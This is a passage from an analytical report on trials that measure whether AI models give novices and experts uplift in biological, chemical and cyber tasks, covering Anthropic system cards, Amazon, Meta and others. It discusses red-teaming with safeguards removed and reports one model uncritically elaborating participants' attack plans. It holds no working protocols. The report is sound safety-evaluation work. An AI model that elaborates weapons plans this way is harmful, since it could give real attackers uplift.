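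The institute's findings on written protocols, including the almost fivefold gain among non-experts, look more alarming than Active Site's result. Hindustan Times reports that the institute also found major models could reliably generate protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. These findings do not necessarily conflict with Active Site's. A protocol describes a general procedure, while Active Site's participants also had to apply one to a particular set of DNA pieces, and many of them made mistakes at that step.

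The UK government has since set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the government is providing £100 million and that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more. A small part of that budget could pay for several trials larger than Active Site's, which cost $1.9 million.

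### Repeating the trial

Active Site's trial tested models from mid-2025, so it is not evidence that a 2026 model is safe to release. The transcripts give a specific reason to expect newer models to do better, but replaying old questions to new models involves no laboratory work, so it cannot show whether better advice leads to success at the bench. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes plans to repeat the trial, and its co-author Luca Righetti says in an essay for METR (2026) that he wants such trials about every six months.

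Repeating the trial at the same size would detect a large difference but probably miss a small one. If 5% of people succeeded with the internet and 25% with new models, a trial with 75 people in each arm would detect the difference about 97% of the time. But if the model arm reached only 11%, as forecast for 2030, and controls stayed at the 6.6% they achieved in 2025, the trial would need about 510 people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the model arm reached only the 7% forecast for 2026, no trial of affordable size could detect the difference. The transcripts are a reason to think the 2026 forecast is too low, though nobody can say by how much.

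Active Site could learn more from the same number of participants if staff corrected mistakes during the trial. In the 2025 trial, someone who chose the wrong DNA could spend weeks on an attempt that was bound to fail, and researchers learned nothing about how well that person would have done with the right DNA. Staff could instead record the choice and then supply the correct materials, as the Los Alamos team's advice on segments implies. Everyone would then attempt the bench work, and researchers could measure separately how much a model improves the plan and how much it improves the bench work. Because an attacker would not have this help, researchers would also need to count how many participants could have finished without it.

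A third arm would test the underlying disagreement more directly. Its participants would have the internet and a correct written plan, prepared by specialists for the harmless tasks, but no model. If they did hardly better than participants with the internet alone, a lack of good advice would not be why novices fail, and better models could raise success only by coaching people through the physical work. If they did much better, bad advice would explain much of the low success rates of 2025, and newer models are already correcting that advice.

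## Trials with trained biologists

Active Site tested beginners, so its result provides little evidence about people with laboratory experience. Few trials have tested experts, and the published ones are all planning trials. Most come from Anthropic, which reports them in its system cards, the documents about tests and safeguards that it publishes with each model.

### Novices or experts

The argument for concentrating on experts is that they can make better use of a model. An expert can often tell when an answer is wrong, whereas some of Active Site's novices followed bad advice for days. An expert also knows what to ask and may need help with only one or two steps. If so, experts will be able to do something dangerous with a model before novices can. A developer that waits for novices to succeed in a trial may by then have released several models that gave experts this ability. Past attackers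 have often had training, too. Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme included a virologist, and a senior US biodefence researcher probably sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

The reply is that there are far more novices. Suppose one person in a million would want to kill on a huge scale, and a country has 300 million people, of whom 200,000 have doctorates in biology. It would then have about 300 willing novices and 0.2 willing experts. If each of them tries once, and a model raises their chances of success by Δp, the expected number of additional successes is

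300 × Δp(novice) + 0.2 × Δp(expert)

Even a model that raised experts' chance of success from zero to 100% would add only 0.2. Raising novices' chance by 1 in 1,500 would add the same amount, and that change is far too small for any trial to detect.

But Sandberg and Nelson's model implies that a novice's chance of success may barely rise when an act has many steps. Suppose an act has six steps, and an AI model doubles a novice's chance of passing each one from 0.1 to 0.2. The novice's overall chance rises by only about 6 in 100,000, which adds 0.02 expected successes among novices. If the same AI model raises an expert's chance at each step from 0.5 to 0.9, it adds 0.1 expected successes among experts. These figures are invented, and they don't account for the possibility that an expert would do something much worse than a novice could.

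Comparing the number of people in each group therefore doesn't settle which group matters more. The argument about timing is stronger, because it gives developers a reason to test experts even if they worry mainly about novices. Researchers have mostly tested novices instead. Gupta and colleagues even define uplift as a gain by someone who isn't a specialist, so under their framework a model could help experts a great deal without providing any uplift.

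### Planning how to reconstruct a virus

Anthropic has repeated one expert trial with several models. People with doctorates in biology write a complete protocol for reconstructing a virus from synthetic DNA, either with a model or with only the internet. Anthropic removes the models' safeguards for the trial. The consultancy Deloitte designed the trial and its rubric. In the most recent version, graders mark each protocol out of 96 and check it for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

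The table gives results for the participants who had a model. A dash means that Anthropic does not state the figure in its text.

| Model | Mean score (out of 1) | Ratio to control | Mean critical failures (of 18) | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.40 | 1.32 | 9.6 | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.50 | 1.82 | 8.4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 1.97 | 5.8 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.52 | – | 6.6 | 3 |
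| Claude Mythos Preview | – | – | 4.3 | 3 |

In its card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported that participants with the model scored 1.97 times as high as the control arm. This ratio compares rubric scores, not the number of people who wrote a workable protocol. It implies that the control arm scored about 0.34. Anthropic later gave slightly different figures for the Opus 4.5 group, a score of 0.61 and 5.6 critical failures. If the control score stayed the same, the ratio would fall to about 1.8.

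The trial is a poor way to rank models. Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as its strongest biology model at the time, yet participants who used it scored lower and made more critical errors than those who used Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.6 group had three days instead of four, although everyone had the same 16 hours of working time. Each group had only ten people, so two or three weak participants could account for the difference.

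In the next round, 12 people had Claude Mythos Preview, ten had Opus 4.6 and six had only the internet. Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview on the task five times without a person. Secondary accounts that give a sample of 33 count these five runs as well as the 28 people. They give mean scores of 0.64 with Mythos Preview and 0.37 without it, but *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the card, puts the control score at 0.27. Anthropic shows the means only in a chart, which also covers the earlier Opus 4.5 trial. That trial had its own control arm, so the two control scores may refer to different groups.

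The critical failures are easier to interpret. Anthropic reports that nobody wrote a complete protocol with Mythos Preview. The best one had two critical failures, and all but two participants had at least four, so every protocol would have failed by the rubric's standard. Their protocols were still significantly better than the control arm's. A trial with 12 people in one arm and six in the other has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap is at least about 1.5 standard deviations, so the model probably helped a great deal.

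A modest fall in the average number of failures can greatly increase the chance of a workable protocol. If the 18 failures were independent and equally likely, the chance of avoiding all of them would be

(1 − 4.3/18)^18 ≈ 0.7%

for someone with Mythos Preview, compared with 0.03% at the Opus 4.6 average of 6.6. Anthropic would consider the result notable if the average fell below 1.8. At that level, about 15% of protocols would have no critical failures. The cut-off therefore looks rather high, since a group could stay just above it while one protocol in seven was workable on paper. Anthropic originally set it higher still, at 4.5, and people with Mythos Preview would have met that standard. The company had already lowered the cut-off in its card for Opus 4.6, so it did not do so in response to the Mythos Preview result.

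The five runs without a person averaged 4.0 critical failures, and their protocols ranked between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of those written by people using the model. A typical biologist therefore didn't improve on the model working alone, though the model had additional tools in those runs. This is some evidence against the claim that experts can correct a model's mistakes. The participants had no background in weapons or defence, and specialists in this type of virus might have caught more errors. But if training adds so little to a written plan, experts may not stay ahead of novices for long, because a novice could hand in the model's protocol unchanged. Experts' advantage would then be mostly in laboratory work, and Anthropic stresses that even experts would find a perfect protocol hard to carry out.

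### Tasks without a known answer

The virology trial uses a published procedure, so it tests whether people can find and assemble existing knowledge. People often worry that experts will create something new. To test this, Anthropic gave 20 people with doctorates in molecular biology up to 20 hours to write reports on novel biological workflows, some with a model and some with only the internet. Anthropic found that those with a model scored about twice as high. But graders did not broadly agree that any plan was highly creative or likely to succeed, and people with Opus 4.6 did no better than people with Opus 4.5.

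The Mythos Preview card describes another trial, in which ten PhD biologists used the model for up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic biological agent. Anthropic mentions no control arm, so "uplift" here means the graders' opinion of how much the model helped. They judged that no plan was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed, and found the results similar to those for earlier models. In some cases, the model added detail to a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it.

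Specialists who probed Mythos Preview in a separate red-teaming exercise constructed largely feasible scenarios. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model multiplies existing skill. That may be right, but the company also accepts that experts can produce such plans without the model, so feasible plans are not evidence of uplift. The specialists' ratings of the model's help are more relevant. The median was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biology experts gave it a 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4.

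Several of these experts independently concluded that the model helps users most in the areas they know least about. One of them warned that people may get this impression because they can't recognise errors outside their own field. This warning applies to any trial in which participants rate their own uplift.

In June 2026, Anthropic switched the scenario trial for Mythos 5 from individuals to five teams of three. Each team had a biologist with a doctorate, an expert in operations and someone skilled at using language models. Anthropic reports that the teams felt moderate to high uplift at most stages, but that every plan still had critical gaps. A mixed team is a better stand-in for an organised group than a biologist working alone. However, the card again describes no control arm, so the trial doesn't measure uplift.

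Anthropic got its strongest sign of expert-level help from a harmless exercise described in the same card. Six biologists with doctorates were each paired with a language-model expert and given 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists, and all six teams had access to Mythos 5. Two of the three generalist teams beat every specialist team on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic suggests that the model made up for the generalists' lack of specialist knowledge.

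The result is some evidence that the specialists had no large advantage. Even if luck alone decided the ranking, generalist teams would take both top places only one time in five. But because every team used the model, the exercise can't show that the specialists would have won without it. Perhaps specialist knowledge never mattered much for this task, or the skill of the language-model experts mattered more.

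Graders also estimated that the teams would have needed between 40 and 95 working days to produce the same work without AI. If the average estimate of 72.5 days is right, Mythos 5 made them about 36 times as fast, assuming eight-hour days. But nobody timed a team working without the model. The virologists who forecast Active Site's results were badly wrong about how novices would perform, so experts' guesses about other people's work deserve some caution.

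### Later models and other developers

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 does not cross its threshold for help with novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that Fable 5, the version for wider release, can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. This claim is about the model's ability, not uplift. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) says that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Fable 5, so the Mythos 5 exercises remain the more informative test.

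Anthropic concluded that the next version, Mythos 5.1, could not replace the rare expertise needed for a novel chemical or biological weapon. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, finds that this conclusion has a similar basis, resting mostly on the model's failure to provide strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated guidance in red-teaming by experts and non-experts. These abilities are sensible to test, but if only a few people decide whether the model failed, a different group could reach a different conclusion.

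Other developers have published less. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025), part of a comparison of seven AI companies, credited only Anthropic with such a trial. It listed none for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, although OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4 included 50 experts. The comparison therefore seems to leave out trials of older models.

### Predicting a danger before it became public

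Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, asked 12 people with graduate training in biology to predict what would happen if someone created and released mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in ordinary life. Answers to a question nobody has answered are hard to mark, but Esvelt had co-authored a technical report on mirror bacteria and could mark the predictions against it. He questioned the participants before the report came out in December 2024. It argued that releasing mirror bacteria could be catastrophic, a conclusion that had surprised its authors.

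Participants had an hour. Ten used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and web search, and two used web search alone. Those with the model averaged 28.5 out of 100, while the other two averaged 43.5. A 2010 magazine article on a related idea scored 36 by the same method.

The model users did no better than the control group, but that group had only two people, too few to tell whether the model helped, hindered or made no difference. The grading adds further doubt, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked out the relevant parts of each response and language models then graded them.

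Esvelt also questioned the models himself, trying not to give away the answer. After 15 minutes, Sonnet's summary scored 80.2. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, scored only 5. Esvelt asked Sonnet for examples and extrapolations, and asked it to reconsider its claims whether or not they were right. The participants had largely accepted Sonnet's first claims, including a false one that misled many of them.

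This supports the argument that better questions get more out of a model, but it also makes it less clear who counts as an expert, because the participants had graduate training and still did badly. Unlike them, Esvelt already knew the answer, which let him avoid irrelevant tangents. He acknowledges that his questions may have leaked hints despite his efforts to prevent it.

Esvelt proposes that models pass through four stages. At first they can't reason about a new threat even with guidance, and then they can do so only for an expert who already knows about it. Later they might reveal the threat to experts who don't know about it, and eventually to unskilled people. If models progress in this order, developers could get early warning by inviting experts to test new models on dangers that are still secret. The evidence is thin, since the study observed only the first two stages, using one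 model at each stage and a single threat. Esvelt also notes that a model could skip a stage, so the warning might never come.

### Designing better trials for experts

Trained biologists vary more in experience than novices, who have almost none. A researcher with three years of cell culture and a professor with twenty years of virology may both qualify for the same trial. When the arms are small, chance can place most of the experienced people in one arm, and this distorts the results more than an uneven split of novices would. Researchers can restrict entry, for example to people two to five years past their doctorate, but this shrinks a pool that is already small. They can also randomise separately within levels of experience, which excludes no one but works poorly when a level contains only two or three people.

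A more efficient approach is a crossover design, in which each person serves as their own control, as ten of the novices did in the 2026 planning trial. Everyone does two matched tasks, one with the model and one without, and half of them start with the model so that practice doesn't favour either condition. If σ is the standard deviation of scores and ρ is the correlation between one person's scores on the two tasks, the standard error of the estimated effect is

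Separate arms of n people each: σ√(2/n)

The same n people in both conditions: σ√(2(1 − ρ)/n)

If ρ is 0.7 and a model raises scores by 0.8 standard deviations, a trial with two separate arms would need about 52 people in total for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, while a crossover trial would need about 10. Because virologists are scarce, this difference could determine whether a trial with them is feasible.

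However, researchers need two tasks of similar difficulty, and learning can carry over from one to the other. Using tasks from different areas of biology would reduce this carryover, but it would also lower ρ, since someone may be strong in one area and weak in the other. If ρ fell to 0.2, the trial would need about 22 people, which is still fewer than half as many as with separate arms.

The endpoint also has to suit experts. Most of them may finish a task unaided, and success rates could then fail to show that a model halves the time they need. In that case, researchers should measure time, or the number of mistakes that would ruin the work. They could also set a task just outside each person's specialty, where an expert is most likely to want help. Anthropic's crop exercise would have been better with both changes, since its most striking figure was an unmeasured time saving.

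To test whether a model could replace rare specialists, the most useful comparison is between generalists with the model and specialists without it. Anthropic's exercise included generalists with the model but no specialists without it. Adding a group of generalists without the model would also show how large an advantage specialists have when neither group uses it. With three teams in each group, such an exercise would still give only a rough answer.

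Grading novelty is the hardest problem. Experts can judge whether a plan seems plausible, but they may dismiss a good idea because it is unfamiliar, and nobody can safely build a dangerous one to check. Esvelt's method supplies a real answer, but only until someone publishes it. Another approach is to use harmless unpublished data. Anthropic and the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics tested models working alone on RNA sequences whose measured properties were unpublished, and scored how well the models' new designs functioned. Researchers could give the same kind of task to biologists with and without a model. The result would depend on a measurement instead of a grader's judgement, although good sequence design is only a small part of what a weapons programme needs.

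No published laboratory trial appears to have measured uplift among experts yet. This gap matters because a skilled person at the bench may notice that a protocol is failing and fix it, and assessing written plans can't measure that ability. For a small first trial, researchers could recruit a few dozen early-career biologists, have each complete two matched, harmless cloning tasks in a crossover design, and record how long they took and how often they had to start again. Participants would already know the basic techniques, so the trial wouldn't need the eight weeks that Active Site gave its beginners.

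## Chemical tasks, where few trials have been published

Nearly all the trials described so far concern biology. No published laboratory trial appears to have measured whether a model helps people do chemical work relevant to weapons. Two planning trials, one by Meta in 2024 and one by Amazon in 2026, include separate results for chemical scenarios. Neither showed clear uplift. Gupta and colleagues, who ran Amazon's trial, list ten earlier human studies. They class nine as wholly or mainly biological and one, by Anthropic, as covering a mix of fields. The list omits Meta's trial, so it may omit others, and governments may have run trials in secret.

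### The two planning trials

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a trial by Meta in which teams of two spent six hours writing a fictional plan for a chemical or biological attack. Some teams had no formal training, while others had some training and practical experience. Control teams had only the internet. The rest also had a Llama 3 model that could run code and search the web and hundreds of preloaded scientific papers. Specialists scored the plans, and Meta found no significant uplift, either overall or in the chemical scenarios alone.

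These tools made the model more likely to help than a bare chatbot. But Meta published no scores, intervals or number of teams, so readers can't tell how large a gain the trial could have missed. If half the teams worked on chemical scenarios, the smallest gap Meta could reliably detect among them was about 1.4 times as large as in the whole trial. Meta nonetheless used the result to judge that releasing Llama 3, an open-weight model that nobody could recall afterwards, carried little risk.

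The chemical part of Amazon's trial had 137 participants. Each wrote a plan for a fictional lone attacker who had $7,500 and wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. In a six-hour session, 45 people used the model and 92 used only a search engine. Forty-five of the search-only participants came back for a four-hour session and revised their plans with the model.

Gupta and colleagues found no gain in the technical quality of the chemical plans. The only sign of uplift was that specialists in terrorism and security rated the revised plans higher on operational matters, close to the trial's cut-off for material uplift. However, nobody revised a plan without the model, so the improvement may have come from four more hours of work. Amazon could have checked this by asking the other 47 controls to revise their plans with a search engine.

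The technical result doesn't rule out a modest gain either. Groups of 45 and 92 give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about half a standard deviation, and the gap would have to be larger to give the same chance after Gupta and colleagues' correction for multiple comparisons.

Amazon's trial also had a reliability test, which the model partly failed in chemistry. Technical specialists gave the model-assisted chemical plans an average 11% chance of causing mass casualties, above a limit of 3% based on past plots. The test ignores the control arm, so it doesn't measure uplift. The 11% estimate also looks too high. The same specialists gave the plans an 11% chance of delivering the agent at all, which implies that almost every delivery would reach the casualty goal. In the incident database that Gupta and colleagues use, only 11 of the 214 plots that led to the use of a chemical agent (about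 5%) caused 100 or more casualties, though many of those attackers may have had smaller aims.

### Why researchers studied biology first

The main reason is the possible scale of harm. A contagious disease can spread far beyond the people first exposed to it, while a chemical harms only the people it reaches. If a pandemic would kill ten million people and a chemical attack 100, the attack would have to be 100,000 times as likely as the pandemic for the expected deaths to be equal. Officials have also heard more about pandemics. TIME describes a briefing on AI and pandemic risk where the speaker produced a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could cause a pandemic if someone assembled them properly.

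Chemical attacks are much more common, though. The database contains 387 chemical plots with an apparent intent to release an agent, against 89 biological ones. Attackers used an agent in 55% of the chemical plots and 26% of the biological ones, and no biological plot caused 100 casualties. In *Author Interview* (Bajema, 2024), the chemist Ryan Stendall calls chemical weapons the "lowest hanging fruit" for malicious actors. Scale was a good reason to start with biology, but it doesn't justify having no chemical laboratory trial several years later.

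Another reason is that governments control many of the ingredients. According to Modern Diplomacy's *Rethinking Chemical Weapons Governance in the Age of AI*, the Chemical Weapons Convention assumes that controlling toxins, ingredients and production facilities is enough to prevent misuse. If an attacker can't get the materials, better advice adds little to the danger. This protection may weaken as laboratories become automated. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty, and its scientific advisers point out in the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that someone could in principle combine AI planning tools with a remote laboratory and never handle the ingredients. Monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment would then show only part of the activity.

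Realistic chemical trials are also hazardous. Beginners in Active Site's trial could practise techniques relevant to dangerous viruses on a virus that can't replicate on its own. Chemistry rarely offers such a safe substitute, because a compound's toxicity and the way a chemist has to handle it both depend on its structure. A task that closely resembled weapons work could injure participants or teach them something dangerous. Even ordinary teaching experiments can cause fires or toxic fumes when a beginner makes a mistake.

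### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, had far more resources than the lone attacker in Amazon's scenario. *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* puts the cult's membership at about 50,000 and its assets at more than $1 billion. The cult employed chemists, acquired more than 100 tons of ingredients and built a secret production plant. Its two nerve-agent attacks, in 1994 and 1995, killed 20 people and made thousands ill.

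Even so, the cult had difficulty producing chemical and biological agents, as *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) describes using accounts from insiders. *The potential terrorist use of large language models* (Miotto) gives the crude method of release as one reason the Tokyo attack did less harm than it might have. The cult's organisation also hindered its work. *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (CNAS, 2011) reports that senior members exaggerated the progress of their projects to please the leader, and that police action made the cult shelve its programmes several times.

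Its biological programme was much less successful. According to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror*, the cult sprayed a toxin near government buildings and military bases in 1990, but the toxin was harmless and nobody noticed. It released anthrax over a neighbourhood in 1993 without injuring anyone. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led the study of the cult, said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas in chemistry, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe".

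The comparison is unusually informative because the same organisation attempted both, with the same money and leaders. But the cult had trained chemists, while its lead biologist was a virologist working with bacteria, so its chemists may have been better suited to their task. The cult could also buy what it needed on the open market, before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. A similar group might find the materials harder to get today.

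The case doesn't show how much a model would have helped. Chemists who already knew the reactions would have gained little from having them explained, but advice on production problems or on planning the attack might have helped them. The only sign of uplift in Amazon's chemical results also concerned operational planning. A trial that scored only chemical knowledge would miss this kind of help.

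### Question sets and expert judgement

Without laboratory trials, most evidence on chemistry comes from testing models alone. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports scores on 408 multiple-choice questions relevant to chemical weapons and explosives. Experts averaged 43.3%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 79.4% and DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, scored 78.9%. These scores don't measure uplift. In *Mind the Chemical Gap*, a commentary on chemical tests, osint4cbrne objects that existing question sets mostly measure what a model knows.

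The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses open-ended questions, whose answers are harder to guess. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes more than 280 questions in each field, covering experiment design, laboratory techniques and general knowledge. Experts with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. The best models scored about 60% higher than the biology experts in relative terms, which implies a score of about 61%, while their lead in chemistry was smaller. Part of this difference arises because the chemists scored higher than the biologists, so a model with 61% in both fields would lead the chemists by only about 27%.

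AISI has less practical evidence on chemistry than on biology. It tested advice on failed experiments in both fields, but the written protocols it checked in a laboratory were all biological, and its comparison of non-experts with and without a model was also in biology. Transformer reported an almost fivefold gain from that comparison, but the figure is an odds ratio of 4.7 (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9), not a ratio of success rates. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, that odds ratio would mean 54% succeeded with a model, a risk ratio of 2.7.

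Developers' system cards add little evidence on chemical tasks. The section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests in Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* contains only biological results. The card for Claude Opus 4 also focused on biology, with tests of virology, biological acquisition and DNA screening. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic makes a single judgement for both fields, treating the model as able to help with known chemical or biological weapons but not novel ones.

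The OPCW's advisers were more concerned by specialised tools than by trials of chatbots. They cite a study in which researchers altered a commercial drug-discovery model to generate tens of thousands of molecules with very high predicted toxicity. Such predictions don't show that anyone can make the molecules, and the study didn't measure whether people could use the output. The advisers recommend that the OPCW keep a list of companies offering AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, develop signs to help governments recognise misuse, and run practical exercises with automated laboratories. Those exercises could also measure uplift if they included a control arm.

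### Whether biological evidence can settle the chemical question

Anthropic and OpenAI each use thresholds that cover chemistry and biology together. A model crosses such a threshold if it gives enough help in either field, so a developer with strong evidence from biology can apply stricter safeguards to both fields without running a chemical trial. This is a sensible precaution if the developer also tests whether the safeguards stop dangerous chemical requests.

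A developer can conclude that a model hasn't crossed a combined chemical and biological threshold only if it has evidence that the model falls short in both fields. Anthropic's judgement that Opus 5 can't help with novel weapons is therefore no stronger than its evidence on chemistry. But the newest automated test for this threshold that MCNAIR identified, in its review of Claude Mythos 5.1, is a biological one that requires models to design RNA sequences.

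Evidence from biology would still be useful for chemistry if uplift in the two fields rose together. Some connection is plausible because both involve finding sources, planning experiments and diagnosing failures. Amazon's trial allows a rough check because it used the same model and grading method in both fields.

| Model-assisted plans in Amazon's trial | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| Rated expert-level | 69% | 19% |
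| Chance of delivery, technical specialists | 11% | 7% |
| Chance of delivery, operational specialists | 23% | 25% |
| Chance of mass casualties, technical specialists | 11% | 2.6% |
| Chance of mass casualties, operational specialists | 19% | 19.6% |

The operational specialists saw little difference between the fields, but the technical specialists rated the chemical plans as considerably more dangerous than the biological ones. The specialists were rating finished plans, so their ratings may reflect the scenarios instead of the model's help, but they do show that a developer can't infer the chemical result from the biological one. On AISI's question sets the difference is reversed, with models further ahead of experts in biology than in chemistry, so no simple adjustment would convert one field's result into the other's. Gupta and colleagues conclude that developers have to evaluate each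 field separately.

If Danzig is right that chemistry depends more on following a recipe, Active Site's null result in biology would offer no reassurance about chemistry. A model that writes good instructions might help a chemist even though it can't teach a novice to grow cells. This difference between the fields would also be an objection to *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, in which Brent and McKelvey (2025) reason from a lone bomb-maker's chemical work to what an untrained person could do in biology.

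### What a safe chemical trial could measure

Researchers could learn a good deal from tasks that have nothing to do with weapons. *A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs* (Stewart, 2024) identifies five ways a model could assist weapons production: suggesting processes, giving technical help, writing code to simulate a process, designing parts, and finding manufacturing services. Each has a harmless counterpart. For example, participants could plan how to make a common teaching compound, simulate the process, or work out why a sample was impure.

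A simulated laboratory would be the safest place to start chemical uplift trials. *ChemDeduce* (2026) provides one with 200 samples, where models try to identify unknown chemicals by choosing experiments and reading the results as text. It has had no human participants. Researchers could give the same problems to people with and without a model, then compare how many samples they identified, how many experiments they needed and how often they chose an unsafe step. This would measure reasoning about experiments, not manual skill.

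Chemistry has an advantage over some biological tasks in laboratory trials because instruments can measure the amount and purity of the compound a person made, which gives a score instead of a pass or fail. Suppose a model improves purity enough to raise the share of people above a pass mark from 30% to 50%. A trial that counted passes would need about 93 people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A trial that compared purity scores would need only about 57 per arm if purity were normally distributed.

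Supervisors would have to stop dangerous mistakes, which might narrow the gap between the arms, as staff help probably did at Los Alamos. They should record each intervention and count it as a failure in the main analysis, even if the participant then continues. The frequency of interventions would be useful evidence, since a model that helps people finish might also make them overconfident about hazards.

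*We Need a Baseline for LLM-Aided Experiments* argues that developers have measured how much hazardous information models give out, but not how useful that information is in absolute terms. A trial with a harmless compound would measure part of that usefulness, but it wouldn't cover controlled ingredients, the handling of highly toxic substances, or delivery. Researchers shouldn't study delivery with an open test of dispersal, because the results could help an attacker even if the test material were harmless.

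Researchers could test the inference from biology directly by running matched chemical and biological tasks in the same trial, with and without a model, and comparing the two gains. If each person did only one task, the trial would need about four times as many people to detect a difference between the gains as to detect a single gain of the same size. Having each person do both a chemical and a biological task would reduce that number. Choosing the tasks would be harder, because a difference in uplift could mean only that one task was easier. *STREAM (ChemBio)* already asks evaluators to disclose how they chose a task and whether they consulted specialists, and a comparison between fields would depend heavily on both.

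## Cyber trials, with people and with models acting alone

Realistic chemical trials are rare partly because chemists lack safe substitutes for dangerous work. Cybersecurity researchers have a good substitute in capture-the-flag exercises, where people try to break into a computer that the organisers have deliberately made vulnerable. Several studies of people using AI have relied on these exercises since 2024. But developers now mostly test models without people, because a model with suitable tools can carry out an attack itself.

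### Meta's trial of Llama 3

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes an early trial that Meta ran with 62 of its employees. The 31 experts had attacked systems professionally to test them, held a hacking qualification or competed in realistic exercises. The other 31 counted as novices, though they had technical backgrounds and could use a Linux command line.

Participants spent an hour attacking a practice computer using a search engine, then an hour attacking a second one using a search engine and an unmoderated version of Llama 3 405B. Each attack had four stages: surveying the target, finding a possible weakness, getting in and taking full control.

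Novices completed 32 stages without the model and 39 with it, out of a possible 124 each time. This 22% increase could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). Novices who reached the same stage in both hours were about nine minutes faster with the model. No novice finished all four stages in either hour. Experts completed 6% fewer stages with the model (p = 0.75) and saved less than two minutes per stage.

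Wan and colleagues concluded that any benefit to novices was marginal and inconsistent, but the trial's design makes it hard to conclude even that. Meta randomised which computer each person attacked first, but everyone worked without the model in the first hour and with it in the second. Practice could have improved the second hour's results, while tiredness or an approaching meeting could have made them worse. The 22% increase might therefore be entirely due to practice, or the model's effect might have been larger than 22%. Meta could have separated these effects by having half the participants start with the model, as in the crossover design.

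Of the 31 novices, 22 said they had learned faster with the model, but participants' opinions of it were only weakly correlated with how much time they saved.

The trial is now mainly of historical interest. Llama 3 gave advice in a chat window that was not connected to the computer under attack, so participants had to copy text back and forth. In a separate test in the same paper, Llama 3 models worked alone through 85 simulated attacks, and every attempt to exploit a flaw failed. People were clearly more capable than the models in 2024, so it made sense to measure what people could do.

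### Competitions without a proper control arm

By 2026, researchers were studying people who used much better models, but usually without a control arm. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) followed 41 of the 95 entrants in a 24-hour university competition. Most were undergraduates. Because all 41 could use an assistant built on Claude models, the study can't measure uplift, but the logs show how people worked with the models.

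Before the competition, most participants expected to work with the assistant by trial and error, but they most often asked it to solve a whole challenge. They usually ran the commands it suggested right away and reported the output a median of 23 seconds after the suggestion. They rejected fewer than 1% of suggestions. The competition's challenge author, who reviewed some of the logs, thought that users who worked this way were little more than an interface between the model and the computer.

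Skill with AI seemed to matter a great deal. Among people with little security knowledge but plenty of experience using AI for security challenges, 64% achieved intermediate or high scores, while 85% of those with little of either solved one challenge or none. The difference may partly reflect general ability, since people who had already solved many challenges with AI were probably good at such puzzles.

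Tang and colleagues also gave the challenges to AI agents running on the same Claude models. The best agent came second on the human scoreboard after running for about four hours, at a cost of about $95. Its score overstates how well agents do in general, because it was the best of 12 combinations of model and agent software, and each could try a challenge up to three times. With the same model, two agents built for hacking contests did much worse than general-purpose ones, which had freer use of tools. A developer that tests a model with poor agent software could therefore badly underestimate the model's abilities.

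*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed a single student, who also co-wrote the paper. She had about six years of experience as a systems engineer but none in hacking. Using an AI agent, she solved four of five challenges from an Austrian competition and gave up on the other after ten hours. One of the four took her seven hours, while earlier competitors who answered a survey averaged under two.

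The 29 survey respondents were not a real control group. They volunteered, reported their own times, and many said they used AI in their own work. Some challenges had results from as few as four of them. The student had already practised with the agent on other puzzles. Her success shows that a technically skilled newcomer can get useful work out of an agent, but it doesn't show how well she would have done without it.

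*Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a much larger comparison from the training company Hack The Box, covering 120 teams that used AI agents and 958 that did not. Experienced teams gained most, and weaker teams did less well. But the company did not assign teams to use agents at random, so the teams with agents may have differed in other ways, such as motivation or budget.

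### A randomised trial with 157 people

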